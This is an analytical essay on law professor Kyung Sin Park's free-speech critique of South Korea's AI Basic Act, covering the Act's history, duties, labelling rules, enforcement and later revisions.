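# Kyung Sin Park's critique of South Korea's AI Basic Act

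## The AI Basic Act and its critic

South Korea's AI Basic Act is a general law on artificial intelligence that took effect on 22 January 2026. Its full title is the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, and some writers in English call it the AI Framework Act. Much of it is meant to promote the Korean AI industry. The rest, modelled loosely on the European Union's AI Act, puts duties on businesses that supply AI. They must tell people when a service uses AI, label AI output, and manage the risks of very large systems and of systems in areas such as hiring or nuclear energy. The Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry) writes the detailed rules and enforces them. Most critics complain that the Act regulates business too heavily or does too little for people whom AI harms, but Kyung Sin Park objects that it burdens speech and thought.

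Park, who also publishes as K.S. Park, is a law professor at Korea University and a co-founder and director of Open Net, a Korean digital rights group. His fullest statement on the Act is the South Korean chapter of a report on AI and free expression that Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) led for The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. Much of his earlier work was litigation. *Kyung Sin Park "KS"*, a profile from UCI Law, where he has been a visiting professor, credits Open Net and a second group, whose law centre he ran, with a series of legal victories. These include cases against the internet real-name law, which made people verify their identity before posting on large sites, and against a law on spreading false news. From 2011 to 2014 he also sat on the Korea Communications Standards Commission, a body of presidential appointees that reviews online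 material and asks platforms and internet providers to remove or block it. In his chapter he calls this administrative censorship, and notes that the commission may act whenever it finds removal "necessary for nurturing sound communication ethics". That experience probably helps explain why he examines the powers the AI Basic Act gives a ministry so closely.

### From nineteen bills to a law under revision

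The government put a general AI law on its agenda in December 2019. A first attempt produced a consolidated bill in February 2023, which lapsed after civil society groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected, mainly to its principle of allowing AI first and regulating it later. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Sangchul Park, 2026) is the source for this history. Sangchul Park, a different person from Kyung Sin Park, teaches law at Seoul National University and advised the ministry in 2021 against copying the European approach.

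The next National Assembly started over with nineteen bills. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a law firm's note on the vote, attributes five to the ruling party of the time, twelve to the opposition and two to members of both. A committee merged them in November 2024, and "high-risk AI" became "high-impact AI" in the process. When the merged bill reached the judiciary committee on 17 December, the chairman urged members to pass it first and fix the unfinished parts by amendment. The full Assembly passed it on 26 December by 260 votes to 1, with three abstentions. Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* points out that the vote took place during the crisis over President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law and impeachment. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025 and had a year to prepare for it.

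The ministry spent most of that year preparing the enforcement decree, the binding regulation that sets the Act's thresholds and exceptions. It missed its own June deadline and published a draft in September 2025. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, dates the draft to 8 September, while Sangchul Park dates it to 17 September. Formal consultation opened on 12 November. The final decree came out on 21 January 2026, and the ministry's guidelines followed the next day, when the Act took effect. Kyung Sin Park's chapter dates from October 2025, when the Act's detailed rules existed only in draft.

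The duties have applied since January 2026, but there is little enforcement yet. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a grace period of at least a year covers fines, investigations and corrective orders, with exceptions for serious cases such as loss of life or human rights violations. The US International Trade Administration also includes investigations, while Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions only a one-year grace period for fines. Until at least January 2027, arguments about the Act's burden will therefore rest mostly on its text.

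The Assembly passed amendments to the Act on 30 December 2025, before it came into force. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), they were promulgated on 20 January 2026, with some provisions effective on 22 January and the rest on 21 July. They cover matters such as public purchasing of AI products, help with the cost of AI services for disadvantaged people, venture funding and research institutes. The structure that Park criticises is still in place, as all the newly inserted articles fall in the chapter on developing the industry in the current table of contents from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026).

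The ministry is working on a revision of the Act that could address Park's critique. In late March 2026 it set up a study group of about fifty people, with separate divisions for legal scholars, industry and civil society. In September a working group began turning the discussions into draft articles. *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (이, 2026), a ZDNet Korea news report, says the drafters may prepare two or more versions of an article where opinion is sharply divided, and that they are also considering AI agents and AI in physical machines. The ministry planned to pursue the reform in the fourth quarter of 2026.

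### Whom the Act binds

Article 2 of the AI Basic Act defines artificial intelligence as "the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities", such as learning, reasoning and judgment. This wording is from *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The definition helps a critic argue that the law regulates thinking.

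High-impact AI has to meet two conditions. The system must be capable of significantly affecting human life, safety or basic rights, and someone must be using it in a listed area. The list covers:

- energy supply, drinking water and nuclear facilities
- health care services and medical devices
- biometric analysis for criminal investigation or arrest
- judgments with a significant effect on a person's rights and duties, such as hiring and loan decisions
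- transport
- decisions by public bodies on matters such as eligibility for services
- the assessment of pupils from early childhood to secondary school

The government can add areas by decree.

The Act puts duties on "AI businesses", which either develop and provide AI or use a developer's AI to provide AI products or services. It puts none on "users", who receive those products or services. The second definition of an AI business looks broad, and many readers took it to include any firm that uses AI in its trade, but the ministry interprets it much more narrowly in its guidelines. Sangchul Park illustrates this with hiring software that one company develops, another resells, and an employer uses to screen job applicants. European law would put duties on the employer for the applicant's benefit. Under the ministry's interpretation, the developer and the reseller are AI businesses and the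 employer is a user, so the law protects the employer and takes the applicant into account only in the article on impact assessment.

The same reading helps people who write or make films with AI. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026) reports that a person who merely uses AI output to make and supply their own content counts as a user. This is a large concession to speakers, but it rests on a guideline, which the ministry can change far more easily than the Assembly can amend a statute.

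The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, but it exempts AI for national defence or security, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains.

### What the Act requires

Article 31 has three transparency rules. A business whose product or service runs on high-impact or generative AI must tell users so in advance. A business that provides generative AI, or a product built on it, must also mark the output as AI-generated. The third rule covers deepfakes, meaning artificial sound, images or video that people could hardly tell from the real thing. The business must ensure that users can clearly recognise that AI made them. If the deepfake is part of an artistic or creative work, the business may give the notice in a way that does not spoil the display or enjoyment of the work.

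The decree softens these rules. It allows a machine-readable watermark instead of a visible label on ordinary output, but not on deepfakes. It also waives some or all of the notice and labelling duties when the use of AI is obvious, for instance from the product's name or the on-screen display, or when a business uses the AI only internally.

Article 32 requires businesses to identify, assess and reduce safety risks throughout the life of very large AI systems, run a system for monitoring and responding to accidents, and send the results to the ministry. The duty applies only if a system meets the decree's compute threshold, uses state-of-the-art technology and poses a risk of broad and significant effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. The threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) in total over the whole of training, which Lee mistakenly gives as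 a rate per second. Sangchul Park, writing in early 2026, found no Korean model of that size and only a few American ones, citing estimates of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations for Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> for GPT-4.5. How businesses should carry out the duty was still unsettled in August 2026, when BSA (2026), a software industry association, asked the ministry to hold back its draft notice on the subject until the wider revision is complete.

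By contrast, Article 33 applies to every AI business, large or small. Before providing AI, or a product or service that uses it, the business must review whether the AI is high-impact. If in doubt, it may ask the ministry to confirm, but the Act does not require it to.

For high-impact AI, Article 34 requires a risk management plan, a plan for explaining the system's results, a plan for protecting users, human oversight, and documents proving that these measures were taken. The explanation plan has to cover the main criteria behind a result and give an overview of the training data, as far as technically feasible. Under the decree, the business keeps the documents for five years and publishes the main points of its plans, except for trade secrets. Digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships are exempt from some or all of these duties if they comply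 with the laws of their own sector.

These duties may apply to very few systems at present. The ministry's guideline mostly excludes systems in which a human takes part in the decision, and officials have named highly automated self-driving cars as almost the only current example of high-impact AI. The statutory list is therefore a better guide to how many businesses could face the heavier duties than to how many do now.

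Article 35 is weaker. A business that provides a product or service using high-impact AI "shall endeavor" to assess its effect on people's basic rights beforehand, and public bodies must give priority to products that have had such an assessment.

Article 36 applies to foreign businesses with no address or place of business in Korea. Such a business must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of four tests:

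- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about US$660 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year
- an average of at least a million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year
- an earlier fine for disobeying an order from the ministry

The representative submits the safety results, handles requests to confirm high-impact status, and supports the measures for high-impact AI.

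### Investigations, orders and fines

Under Article 40, the ministry may investigate suspected breaches of the labelling rules, the safety duties for large systems and the duties for high-impact AI. It can demand data and inspect premises. If it finds a breach, it can order the business to stop or correct it. Article 43 provides for fines of up to 30 million won (about US$21,000).

Shin & Kim's guide lists three breaches that carry a fine: failing to give advance notice, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and disobeying a corrective order. Cooley adds refusing an inspection. Failing to label is not among these breaches. Lee writes that xAI, the maker of Grok, would face a fine for unlabelled images, but the fine would apply only if xAI disobeyed a corrective order. Kyung Sin Park writes that the Act stipulates no penalty for failing to label. That is true of the failure itself,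 but a business that ignores the resulting order can be liable for the same 30 million won as one that never gave notice. The same applies to the safety duties in Article 32, which Park also describes as carrying no penalty.

| Provision | Who is bound | Duty | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art. 31(1) | AI businesses offering products or services that use high-impact or generative AI | Tell users in advance | Fine |
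| Art. 31(2) | AI businesses providing generative AI or products or services using it | Mark output as AI-generated | Corrective order; fine for disobeying it |
| Art. 31(3) | AI businesses providing deepfakes | Give clear notice or a clear label | Corrective order; fine for disobeying it |
| Art. 32 | AI businesses with systems above the compute threshold that meet the two further tests | Manage risks, monitor accidents, report to the ministry | Corrective order; fine for disobeying it |
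| Art. 33 | All AI businesses | Review whether the AI is high-impact | None of its own |
| Art. 34 | AI businesses providing high-impact AI or products or services using it | Risk, explanation and user protection plans; human oversight; records | Corrective order; fine for disobeying it |
| Art. 35 | AI businesses offering products or services that use high-impact AI | Try to assess effects on basic rights | None of its own |
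| Art. 36 | Foreign AI businesses that meet one of the four tests | Appoint a domestic representative | Fine |

### The terms of Park's argument

Article 21 of the South Korean Constitution guarantees freedom of speech and prohibits licensing and censorship, but it also forbids speech that violates the honour or rights of others. Park assesses the AI Basic Act against that guarantee and against free speech law in other countries, using three concepts. Compelled speech is a legal requirement to say something one otherwise wouldn't, which free speech law treats as a restriction that needs justification. Prior restraint is official control of expression before publication, or control by an administrative body without court review. Proportionality is the requirement that a restriction on a right be no more severe than the harm it prevents justifies.

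Park argues that AI automates thinking and expression, which free speech law protects because they do no harm in themselves. He concludes that the state may burden this automation only in proportion to the danger of how people use it. He accepts extra rules for uses that are dangerous even without AI, such as nuclear energy, but argues that much of the Act imposes duties merely because the software is AI.

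## Park's case against regulating AI as such

Park sees AI as the latest step in the history of automation, after farming, transport and calculation. He thinks it may be the last, because it automates thinking or decision-making. He does not object to regulating automation in general. In his chapter for Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, he writes that automating a harmless activity always brings regulation, because automation amplifies whatever risk the activity already carried. For example, states require a licence for driving but not for walking, running or cycling, because a motor makes movement more dangerous to the driver and to everyone nearby.

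Park argues that the risk of thinking depends entirely on the activity it is applied to. He relies on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows the state to restrain people only to prevent harm to others. Thinking, imagining and feeling harm nobody, and in Park's view that is why freedom of opinion and expression protects them. He asks whether driverless cars crowding the streets would be a risk of thinking or a risk of driving. A legislature that wants to burden AI must therefore identify a danger in the particular use and keep the burden proportionate to it.

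Park supports this with two comparisons, the first with older software. People have long used programs to write, draw and communicate, and states did not regulate that use even though the programs amplify whatever harm the resulting speech can do. Park does not see large language models as a reason to start. The second comparison is with reading. Before language models, he writes, an author might consult 20 books for an article. An author using a model in effect consults a billion, most of them useless for the purpose. The model replaces the labour and experience needed to find the right 20, so a novice or a ten-year-old could write an article of similar quality. He concludes that, apart from opening elite activities to more people, "AI does not import any inherent danger".

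This is persuasive for writing and research, but it is harder to apply to decisions about other people, because Park treats "decision-making or thinking" as one thing. A loan officer who privately thinks an applicant is a bad risk harms no one, but the bank's refusal may. When software issues the refusal, the thought and the act are the same event. Park can reply that the danger then lies in lending, just as it lay in driving. That saves the principle but concedes a lot, since businesses sell much of their AI for activities that affect people. Mill also drew the line by circumstances. He would have let a newspaper print that corn dealers starve the poor, but would have allowed punishment for saying so to an angry mob outside a dealer's house.

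Park's comparison with older software also fits only part of what the Act regulates. In a talk at the Global Free Speech Summit in Nashville on 3–4 October 2025, which Open Net (2025) published, he said that the Korean and European laws burden a protected activity merely because people carry it out with "a particular type of software", one that produces the most probable response to a prompt. That description fits generative AI, but the Act's definition of an AI system, in CSET's translation, covers anything AI-based that infers predictions, recommendations or decisions with some degree of autonomy and adaptability. A credit-scoring model that generates no text could qualify. Some of the labelling rules apply specifically to generative AI, but the duties for high-impact AI and for very large systems do not. Park could extend his argument to all software that draws inferences, but it would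 then concern much more than language models.

### Research and internal use

Park credits the Act for excluding research and back-office work, since its duties fall only on businesses that provide something in the market. He considers this significant because freedom of expression protects such work as well as publication. The EU's AI Act expressly exempts scientific research and testing before release, and it provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which firms can try out products under supervision. The Korean Act has no equivalents, but Park considers this harmless because the Act does not cover those activities.

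The ministry has since taken the same view of internal use. Sangchul Park reports that its guideline excludes companies that use AI internally to develop products or services for their own business.

Kyung Sin Park may be too generous to the law, though, when he writes that it does not affect AI development itself. The Article 32 duties cover the whole life of a very large system, including its training. Article 34 requires a supplier of high-impact AI to give an overview of its training data, which is hard to do without tracking the data during development. Articles 31, 33, 34 and 35 all concern an AI business that provides something, whereas Article 32 refers only to an AI system above the compute threshold. Read literally, Article 32 could oblige a company that sells one AI service to manage the risks of a larger model that it keeps for its own use, though a laboratory that sells nothing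 would still be outside the Act.

### High-impact AI

Park's principle allows heavier rules for dangerous uses, and in his chapter he accepts the high-impact category on that ground. He thinks its effect on free speech is "generally contained", and compares it to a law that punishes only speech creating a clear and present danger. Nuclear energy needs regulation whether or not an operator uses AI. Most of the listed fields are already heavily regulated. Where a machine takes over the decisions in such a field, he finds one more layer of regulation reasonable because no human is making them.

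In Nashville the same month, he argued nearly the opposite. He said that high-risk fields already have their own regulations because they are high-risk, and that an additional AI law may only make it harder to use the new software to meet existing safety and fairness standards. According to Open Net's text, he warned that such laws could limit AI's ability to make safer and more ethical decisions, and could end up "making those areas less safe and less fair". He added that the Act gives the government a prominent role in vetting high-impact AI, which makes censorship possible.

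Part of the conflict disappears if the two statements address different questions, since a law can be constitutional and still be a bad idea. In the chapter Park asks whether the state may add these rules without violating free speech, and in the talk he asks whether the rules do any good. But the questions overlap, because Korea's Constitutional Court, like many others, judges proportionality partly by whether a measure is a suitable means to its aim. If an extra layer of rules made nuclear plants less safe, it would fail that test, and Park could no longer call it reasonable. He also treats a field's existing rules as evidence in the chapter that the field is dangerous enough to justify more, but in the talk as evidence that more are unnecessary.

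Park offered no evidence in the talk that would settle the matter, such as a standard that AI would struggle to meet because of the Act or a safer system that the Act had kept off the market. The mechanism he has in mind is still plausible. A supplier that replaces conventional control software with high-impact AI takes on the paperwork and human oversight that Article 34 requires, which it could avoid by keeping the old software. If the AI would have been safer, those requirements delay an improvement. Sangchul Park makes a related argument that general AI laws are prone to overregulation and duplication because the harms AI causes are often inseparable from the traditional harms of each field.

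Since Kyung Sin Park wrote, the government has moved some way towards both of his positions. The decree's exemptions from the Article 34 duties include nuclear facilities, which Park had used as an example of a justified extra layer of regulation. The government has cut that layer back, as the Nashville argument would recommend. Hiring and public services have no such exemption, but the ministry's guideline counts AI in those fields as high-impact mainly when the process is fully automated, which is close to the chapter's reason for accepting the extra rules. Park's objection about duplication is now strongest in fields where existing law is dense but the decree grants no exemption. Railways may be an example, since the guideline lists trains and their control systems.

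### Reviewing one's own AI

The Act requires every AI business to review in advance whether its AI is high-impact, and Park objects to imposing this duty on all of them. He notes that the Act sets no penalty for skipping the review or getting it wrong, but he is troubled by the assumption behind the review that using AI is dangerous enough in itself to require a check. He goes further and writes that the duty "effectively forces submission to the government of all AI businesses".

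The text of Article 33 does not support that as a statement of law. A business must review whether its product is high-impact, but in Sangchul Park's translation it "may request" the ministry's confirmation. A company that concludes its product is not high-impact has nothing to file. If it does ask, the ministry decides the product's category but has no power under Article 33 to refuse its launch. Kyung Sin Park accepts that the rule is not prior restraint, because the Act does not make government approval a condition of using AI, but he sees a similarity. Courts distrust prior restraint partly because it makes people reveal to the government thoughts they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

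Park's claim therefore depends on the word "effectively". He reasons that a business that guesses wrong will have neglected the duties for high-impact AI and will risk penalties, so it will ask the ministry to be safe. Some cautious firms probably will, but the maximum fine is only 30 million won. The ministry could fine such a business directly for not telling users in advance that its product runs on high-impact AI, but could fine it for neglecting the Article 34 duties only if it disobeyed a corrective order. The current guideline is also so narrow that few businesses have much reason to be unsure whether their AI is high-impact. The pressure to ask would grow if the government added new areas to the list or the ministry widened its guideline. Comparing the number of businesses that ask for confirmation with the number that offer AI would be a fair test of his claim.

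Park's objection does hold for the compulsory review. Suppose two companies sell tools for ranking job applicants, one using a fixed points formula and the other using machine learning. Only the second company has to carry out the review, even if both tools produce the same ranking, so the law burdens it because of its software. The burden is light, though, because the company mainly has to compare its product with a list, and under Park's own test a light burden needs only a modest justification.

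### Safety duties for very large systems

Park has a stronger case against Article 32, which, as he describes it, imposes duties based on the amount of computation used in training, regardless of how the AI is used. He writes that speech deserves restriction when it is likely to cause external harm, a standard he calls by the American phrase "a clear and present danger". Yet businesses above the computation threshold must take safety measures and report on them when the government "has not produced any reason to believe AI presents a clear danger". He finds this hard to reconcile with due process. He also points out that noncompliance could be the basis for civil liability.

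The decree addresses part of this criticism, because computation alone does not trigger the duty. The system must also pose a broad and significant risk. Sangchul Park says the duty is in line with the declarations from the AI safety summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, and traces it in part to a California bill that the governor vetoed. But declarations of concern are not evidence of danger, so Kyung Sin Park had reason to ask for more when he wrote in October 2025.

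More evidence has since come from the AI Security Institute, part of the British government. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network had stronger security controls than the institute's earlier simulations, and the institute had not planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The institute had reported the first success by any model against a small, weakly defended network only in April. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

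This result counts against the comparison with 20 books. Park regards wider access to expert activities as the one real change that AI brings, and for writing articles it is surely a gain. Breaking into networks is different, since networks are safe partly because few people can do it. The result also counts against the idea that risk belongs to the use, because the same general-purpose model can draft an essay or find a route into a company's systems. A regulator that waits for a dangerous application may have no separate product to regulate before someone carries out an attack. This is an argument for attaching some duties to the model itself.

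The test does not show that the public faces this danger today. OpenAI's models ran with their cyber safeguards off, so the institute says the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public deployment. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, safeguards are the kind of risk reduction that Article 32 requires. Testing a model without them gives a good idea of what it could do if its developer took no such measures, though it provides little evidence of how often people will misuse the released product.

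The result also does not refute the claim that thinking is harmless. Breaking into a network is an act, and the law punishes it whether or not the intruder uses AI. The test measured hacking ability, not training computation, so it does not show whether 10<sup>26</sup> operations is the right threshold. A larger model might lack hacking skills that a smaller one learns.

How much this weakens Park's argument depends on the standard of proof. "Clear and present danger" is a test for punishing or suppressing speech, and Article 32 does neither. A business may still offer its model if it manages the risks and reports to the ministry. Proportionality, Park's more general test, should require less evidence for such a burden. By that standard, his premise that there is no reason to see a clear danger has become much harder to defend, at least for the most capable models. He could still argue that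 particular requirements are excessive, since Sangchul Park describes those in the ministry's January 2026 safety guideline as rigorous.

### Ministry orders

Park is concerned that Article 40 lets ministry officials order a business to stop a practice without first going to court. He writes that this looks like prior restraint where the use of AI is a communicative activity, and that the highest courts of many states have consistently rejected such powers. He cites decisions from the United States, France, the Philippines and Turkey, among others. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the US Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that pressed distributors to stop selling books it considered unsuitable for the young. "Consistently" is too strong, because his list also includes Poland's challenge to an EU copyright rule that leads platforms to filter uploads, and the EU's Court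 of Justice dismissed that challenge.

Park then concedes most of the point. He writes that free speech is not absolute and that administrative bodies may regulate it under certain conditions. He also accepts that safety measures target "substantive evils", not speech, and that labelling requirements do not directly block speech. In his conclusion, he claims only that the involvement of administrative bodies in how AI makes decisions "may constitute unjustified censorship".

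The Korea Communications Standards Commission, on which Park sat, reviews particular posts and asks for their removal because of what they contain. Under Article 40, the ministry acts on breaches of the Act's duties and has no general power to judge the opinions in an AI system's output. Part of Park's objection remains, however, because an order to stop could take an entire chatbot offline, along with a great deal of lawful expression, until its labels were in order. The business could challenge the order in an administrative court, but under Korean law filing the case does not by itself suspend the order, so the service might stay offline while the judges considered it. Requiring the ministry to get a court's approval before suspending a service that produces speech would meet Park's objection without weakening the safety duties.

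### The domestic representative

Park also objects to requiring foreign AI businesses above a certain size to appoint a representative in Korea. He accepts a similar rule in data protection law, which human rights groups have supported, because companies that process personal data put people's privacy at risk. He argues that merely using AI carries no comparable risk, unless one assumes that automated decision-making is dangerous in itself. He notes that domestic businesses have no such duty and thinks the rule abolishes a foreign company's right to communicate anonymously with people in Korea.

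The rule treats foreign and domestic businesses differently because it applies only to companies without premises in Korea, and the ministry can already find and inspect the rest. The representative's tasks all serve the Act's other duties, so the rule is mainly a means of enforcing them. If those duties are justified, the rule doesn't need to address a separate danger. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Korea had to tighten its equivalent data protection rule in 2025 because foreign companies had been naming unrelated third parties as their agents.

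The anonymity argument is weak for businesses that meet the size tests. A company with a million daily users in Korea or a trillion won in revenue is seldom anonymous, and a small developer who releases a model under a pseudonym will normally fall below every threshold. Park's objection to the total revenue test is stronger, because that test does not depend on how much AI a company offers or how risky that AI is. A large foreign publisher with no office in Korea could need a representative for offering Korean readers an AI tool that summarises its articles, even if hardly anyone uses it.

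## Labels on AI-generated output

Article 31 affects speech more directly than any other part of the AI Basic Act, because its rules on advance notice, output labels and deepfakes require businesses to make disclosures. The ministry's transparency guideline of January 2026 explains how to comply, and Shin & Kim's *The AI Basic Act and the Content Industry* (2026) summarises the guideline.

Advance notice is the easiest duty to meet. A business can put it in the terms of use, on the screen or, for an offline service, on a sign that customers will see before they start. Sangchul Park is unsure whether such general disclosure meets the statute's requirement of prior notice to users.

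The labeling requirement depends on where the output goes. If it stays inside the service, a logo or notice on the screen is enough, and a tool that helps people draft documents does not have to mark each result. Once a user downloads or shares the output, the file must carry the label. For text, this can be a line in the document's header or an entry in its metadata, the descriptive data stored with a file. If only a machine can read the label, the business must also tell the user at least once that AI made the file.

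The deepfake rule is stricter and normally requires a video to carry a visible label throughout playback. For an artistic or creative work, the business may show the notice apart from the main content or use an invisible mark.

### Compelled speech and anonymity

Kyung Sin Park calls these duties compelled speech because they make the creator of a product disclose the use of AI. In his chapter for Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, he adds that freedom of expression includes the right to speak anonymously, in any language, and even in code that others cannot read. He cites a 2015 report by David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression. Park finds it unclear how a state could justify making people reveal the software they used if they may conceal who they are and what they are saying.

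The comparison with anonymity is strained because a label on an AI-generated picture does not reveal who asked for it, whereas the internet real-name law took away anonymity. The wider right not to speak is a better basis for the objection. Readers may discount even a good essay once they learn that AI helped with it, so a compulsory label can reduce a writer's audience.

Park concedes that a label does not directly block speech. How much justification a labeling requirement needs depends partly on who has to speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the US Supreme Court let a state require lawyers to add facts about costs to their advertisements. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. A company that sells an image generator is more like the advertising lawyer, and a novelist is more like the person with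 the leaflets. Much of Park's objection therefore depends on whether Article 31 binds the company or the novelist.

### The journalist with Copilot

Park illustrates the burden with people who write for a living. He concludes that any journalist, academic or creative writer who uses Copilot, the generative AI assistant Microsoft offers throughout its Office programs, will have to label the result or notify customers. He also considers a news article an "AI good" under the Act if a journalist at a commercial outlet polishes it with ChatGPT. The requirement does not apply to a casual YouTuber who uploads AI-made videos, because that person is not conducting a business.

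He bases his reading on Article 2, under which he thinks an AI product is anything that someone used AI to develop, make or distribute. That would include many newspapers. But the term can also mean a product that runs on AI while the customer uses it, such as a chatbot, and most of Article 31 fits this meaning better. The advance notice must state that the product operates on AI, which a printed novel does not. The label must state that generative AI made the product's output, which makes sense for a chatbot but not for a news article, because an article has no output.

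The deepfake rule gives Park more support. It applies to businesses that provide deepfakes, a description that fits a film studio at least as well as a software company. The allowance for artistic works also suggests that the Assembly had film-makers and galleries in mind.

For now, the ministry's narrow reading of the Act spares these writers. *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?*, a report in The Asia Business Daily, says the transparency guideline excludes people who use AI as a tool for work or creative purposes, and Sangchul Park finds the same position in the guideline on high-impact AI. Examples that Shin & Kim take from the guidelines or add themselves show how this works:

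| Activity | Status | Duties under Article 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and providing a system such as ChatGPT | AI business | Yes |
| Offering film producers an AI service that makes actors look younger | AI business | Yes |
| Producing a film with that service | User | No |
| Making YouTube videos with Sora, OpenAI's video generator | User | No |
| Streaming the finished film | Neither | No |
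| Running a game in which players interact with AI characters | AI business | Yes |

Earning money from the work makes no difference, contrary to Kyung Sin Park's contrast between the journalist and the casual YouTuber. In the Copilot example, Microsoft must give the notice and label the exported file, and the journalist may publish the article without a label. Shin & Kim point out that the law does not directly penalize a user who removes a label. Park wrote before the guideline came out, but his example does not match how the ministry now applies the law.

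### What is left of the objection

The law still compels the companies that make AI tools to speak, through labels that appear on their customers' work. Suppose a satirist exports a realistic video of a government minister. The tool's provider must decide whether the clip is an artistic or creative work, perhaps before it knows where the satirist will show it. A cautious provider will put a logo on the whole clip. The satirist may crop the logo out, but leaving artists to remove a label that the law required is a clumsy way to respect artistic freedom.

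It is also sometimes hard to distinguish using a tool from providing a service. A newspaper that publishes an article polished with AI is a user, but it probably becomes an AI business if it offers readers a chatbot that answers questions from its archive. A novelist could become one too by releasing an interactive story with AI characters. Shin & Kim advise assessing each case separately, because the classification depends on a business's role and how it operates. The burden in these examples is modest, since a notice on the screen is usually enough, and the reader really is interacting with a machine.

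The exemption for writers is less secure than it looks, because the ministry can revise its guidelines and they do not bind the courts. The ministry issued a revised version on 27 January 2026, five days after the original, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guideline on Artificial Intelligence Transparency Obligations*. Sangchul Park thinks the Act's phrase about businesses that use AI fits those that deploy it in their own work more naturally than those that develop or resell it. He is writing about companies that use AI in hiring, not about novelists, but a court that agreed with him would need another reason to exempt commercial writers.

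A change in the statute could also remove the exemption. The presidential council on AI strategy has told the ministry to amend the transparency rules, and Sangchul Park, a member of the council, recommends making deployers responsible for disclosing AI use to the people it affects. The EU already requires deployers to put visible labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025). That text could include journalism, although the EU exempts text that a human has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. If Korea adopted the duty without the EU's exemption, the journalist in Kyung Sin Park's example would have to label the article.

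### Deception and lost labels

The ministry describes watermarks as a minimum safeguard against the misuse of deepfakes, and there is a serious argument for them. People treat a recording as evidence that something happened. A viewer may be unable to tell that a good deepfake is fake, while the company whose software made it can easily label it. A label leaves the speaker free to publish, and no official has to decide whether the content is true. It also protects honest speakers, because genuine recordings lose their value as evidence when any of them might be fake. For realistic video and audio, this seems a strong enough reason to require a short factual label.

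In a talk on 27 October to lawmakers, officials and experts from Taiwan, Japan and Korea, Park said that people accept deepfakes without checking them against reality (Open Net, 2025). He also said that a local police force in Korea had used a legal AI tool when dismissing a child welfare complaint and had cited a case that does not exist. The Act's labels would have done little for the person who complained, because the police knew they were using AI and, under the ministry's interpretation, would be users with no duty to tell anyone else.

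Sangchul Park criticises Article 31 for requiring notice to people who already know they are using AI instead of those whom its output might deceive. The rule for exported files is meant to reach people who might be deceived, but anyone can crop a logo from an image or trim a notice from a clip. He considers invisible watermarks more effective, but says that the technology is still maturing and that platforms would have to agree on shared standards for detecting them.

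In *AI기본법 ‘표시의무’, 현장은 무엇을 고민하는가*, an issue paper giving the author's own views, 정주연 (2026), a specialist at the Korean start-up support organisation Startup Alliance, describes further difficulties that start-ups report. Industry largely accepts the purpose of the labels, but firms do not know how much AI involvement makes something AI-generated, for example when a person writes a draft and AI corrects a few sentences, or when a person designs a picture and AI fills in the background. Firms are also unsure about software that converts content from one form to another, such as a tool that reads books aloud to blind people. Because there are few examples of when AI use is obvious enough for the decree's exemption, cautious firms may label everything.

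Labels on text are especially fragile because copying and pasting the words can remove them. Too many labels could also cause warning fatigue, in which people stop noticing labels and miss the ones on dangerous deepfakes. 정주연 proposes strong labels for deepfakes that violate a person's rights, false information about elections or finance, and fraud, with lighter rules or exemptions for uses such as grammar correction and summaries. This is close to Kyung Sin Park's test of proportionality, because labeling proofread text prevents so little harm that even the small burden it imposes is hard to justify.

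### Extending the duty to posters and platforms

A bill before the National Assembly would require labels from people like the journalist in Park's example, whom the AI Basic Act's labeling rule does not cover. Democratic Party lawmaker Cho In-cheol announced the bill in January 2026, just before the Act took effect, according to the Korean technology news outlet Digital Today. It would amend the Information and Communications Network Act, which governs online services, to require anyone who makes or edits AI-generated content and posts it to label it. Users could not remove or damage the labels, and platforms would have to maintain them.

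The bill would revive the compelled speech objection in a stronger form than Park gave it, because the duty to label would fall on individual speakers whether or not they were in business, including casual YouTubers as well as journalists. The bill does address a real weakness in the current rules, since a label that anyone may remove gives little protection against someone who intends to deceive. But that person is the least likely to obey, and honest users would have to work out how much AI help makes a post AI-generated. A duty limited to realistic depictions of people or events would serve the purpose with much less compelled speech.

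The bill would also let the broadcasting and communications regulator ask platforms for temporary measures before the usual committee had reviewed the material, if another government agency requested it and there were serious concerns about harm to life or property. In February 2026, Shin & Kim described the bill as pending, and in April 정주연 wrote that changes to the network law were still under discussion.

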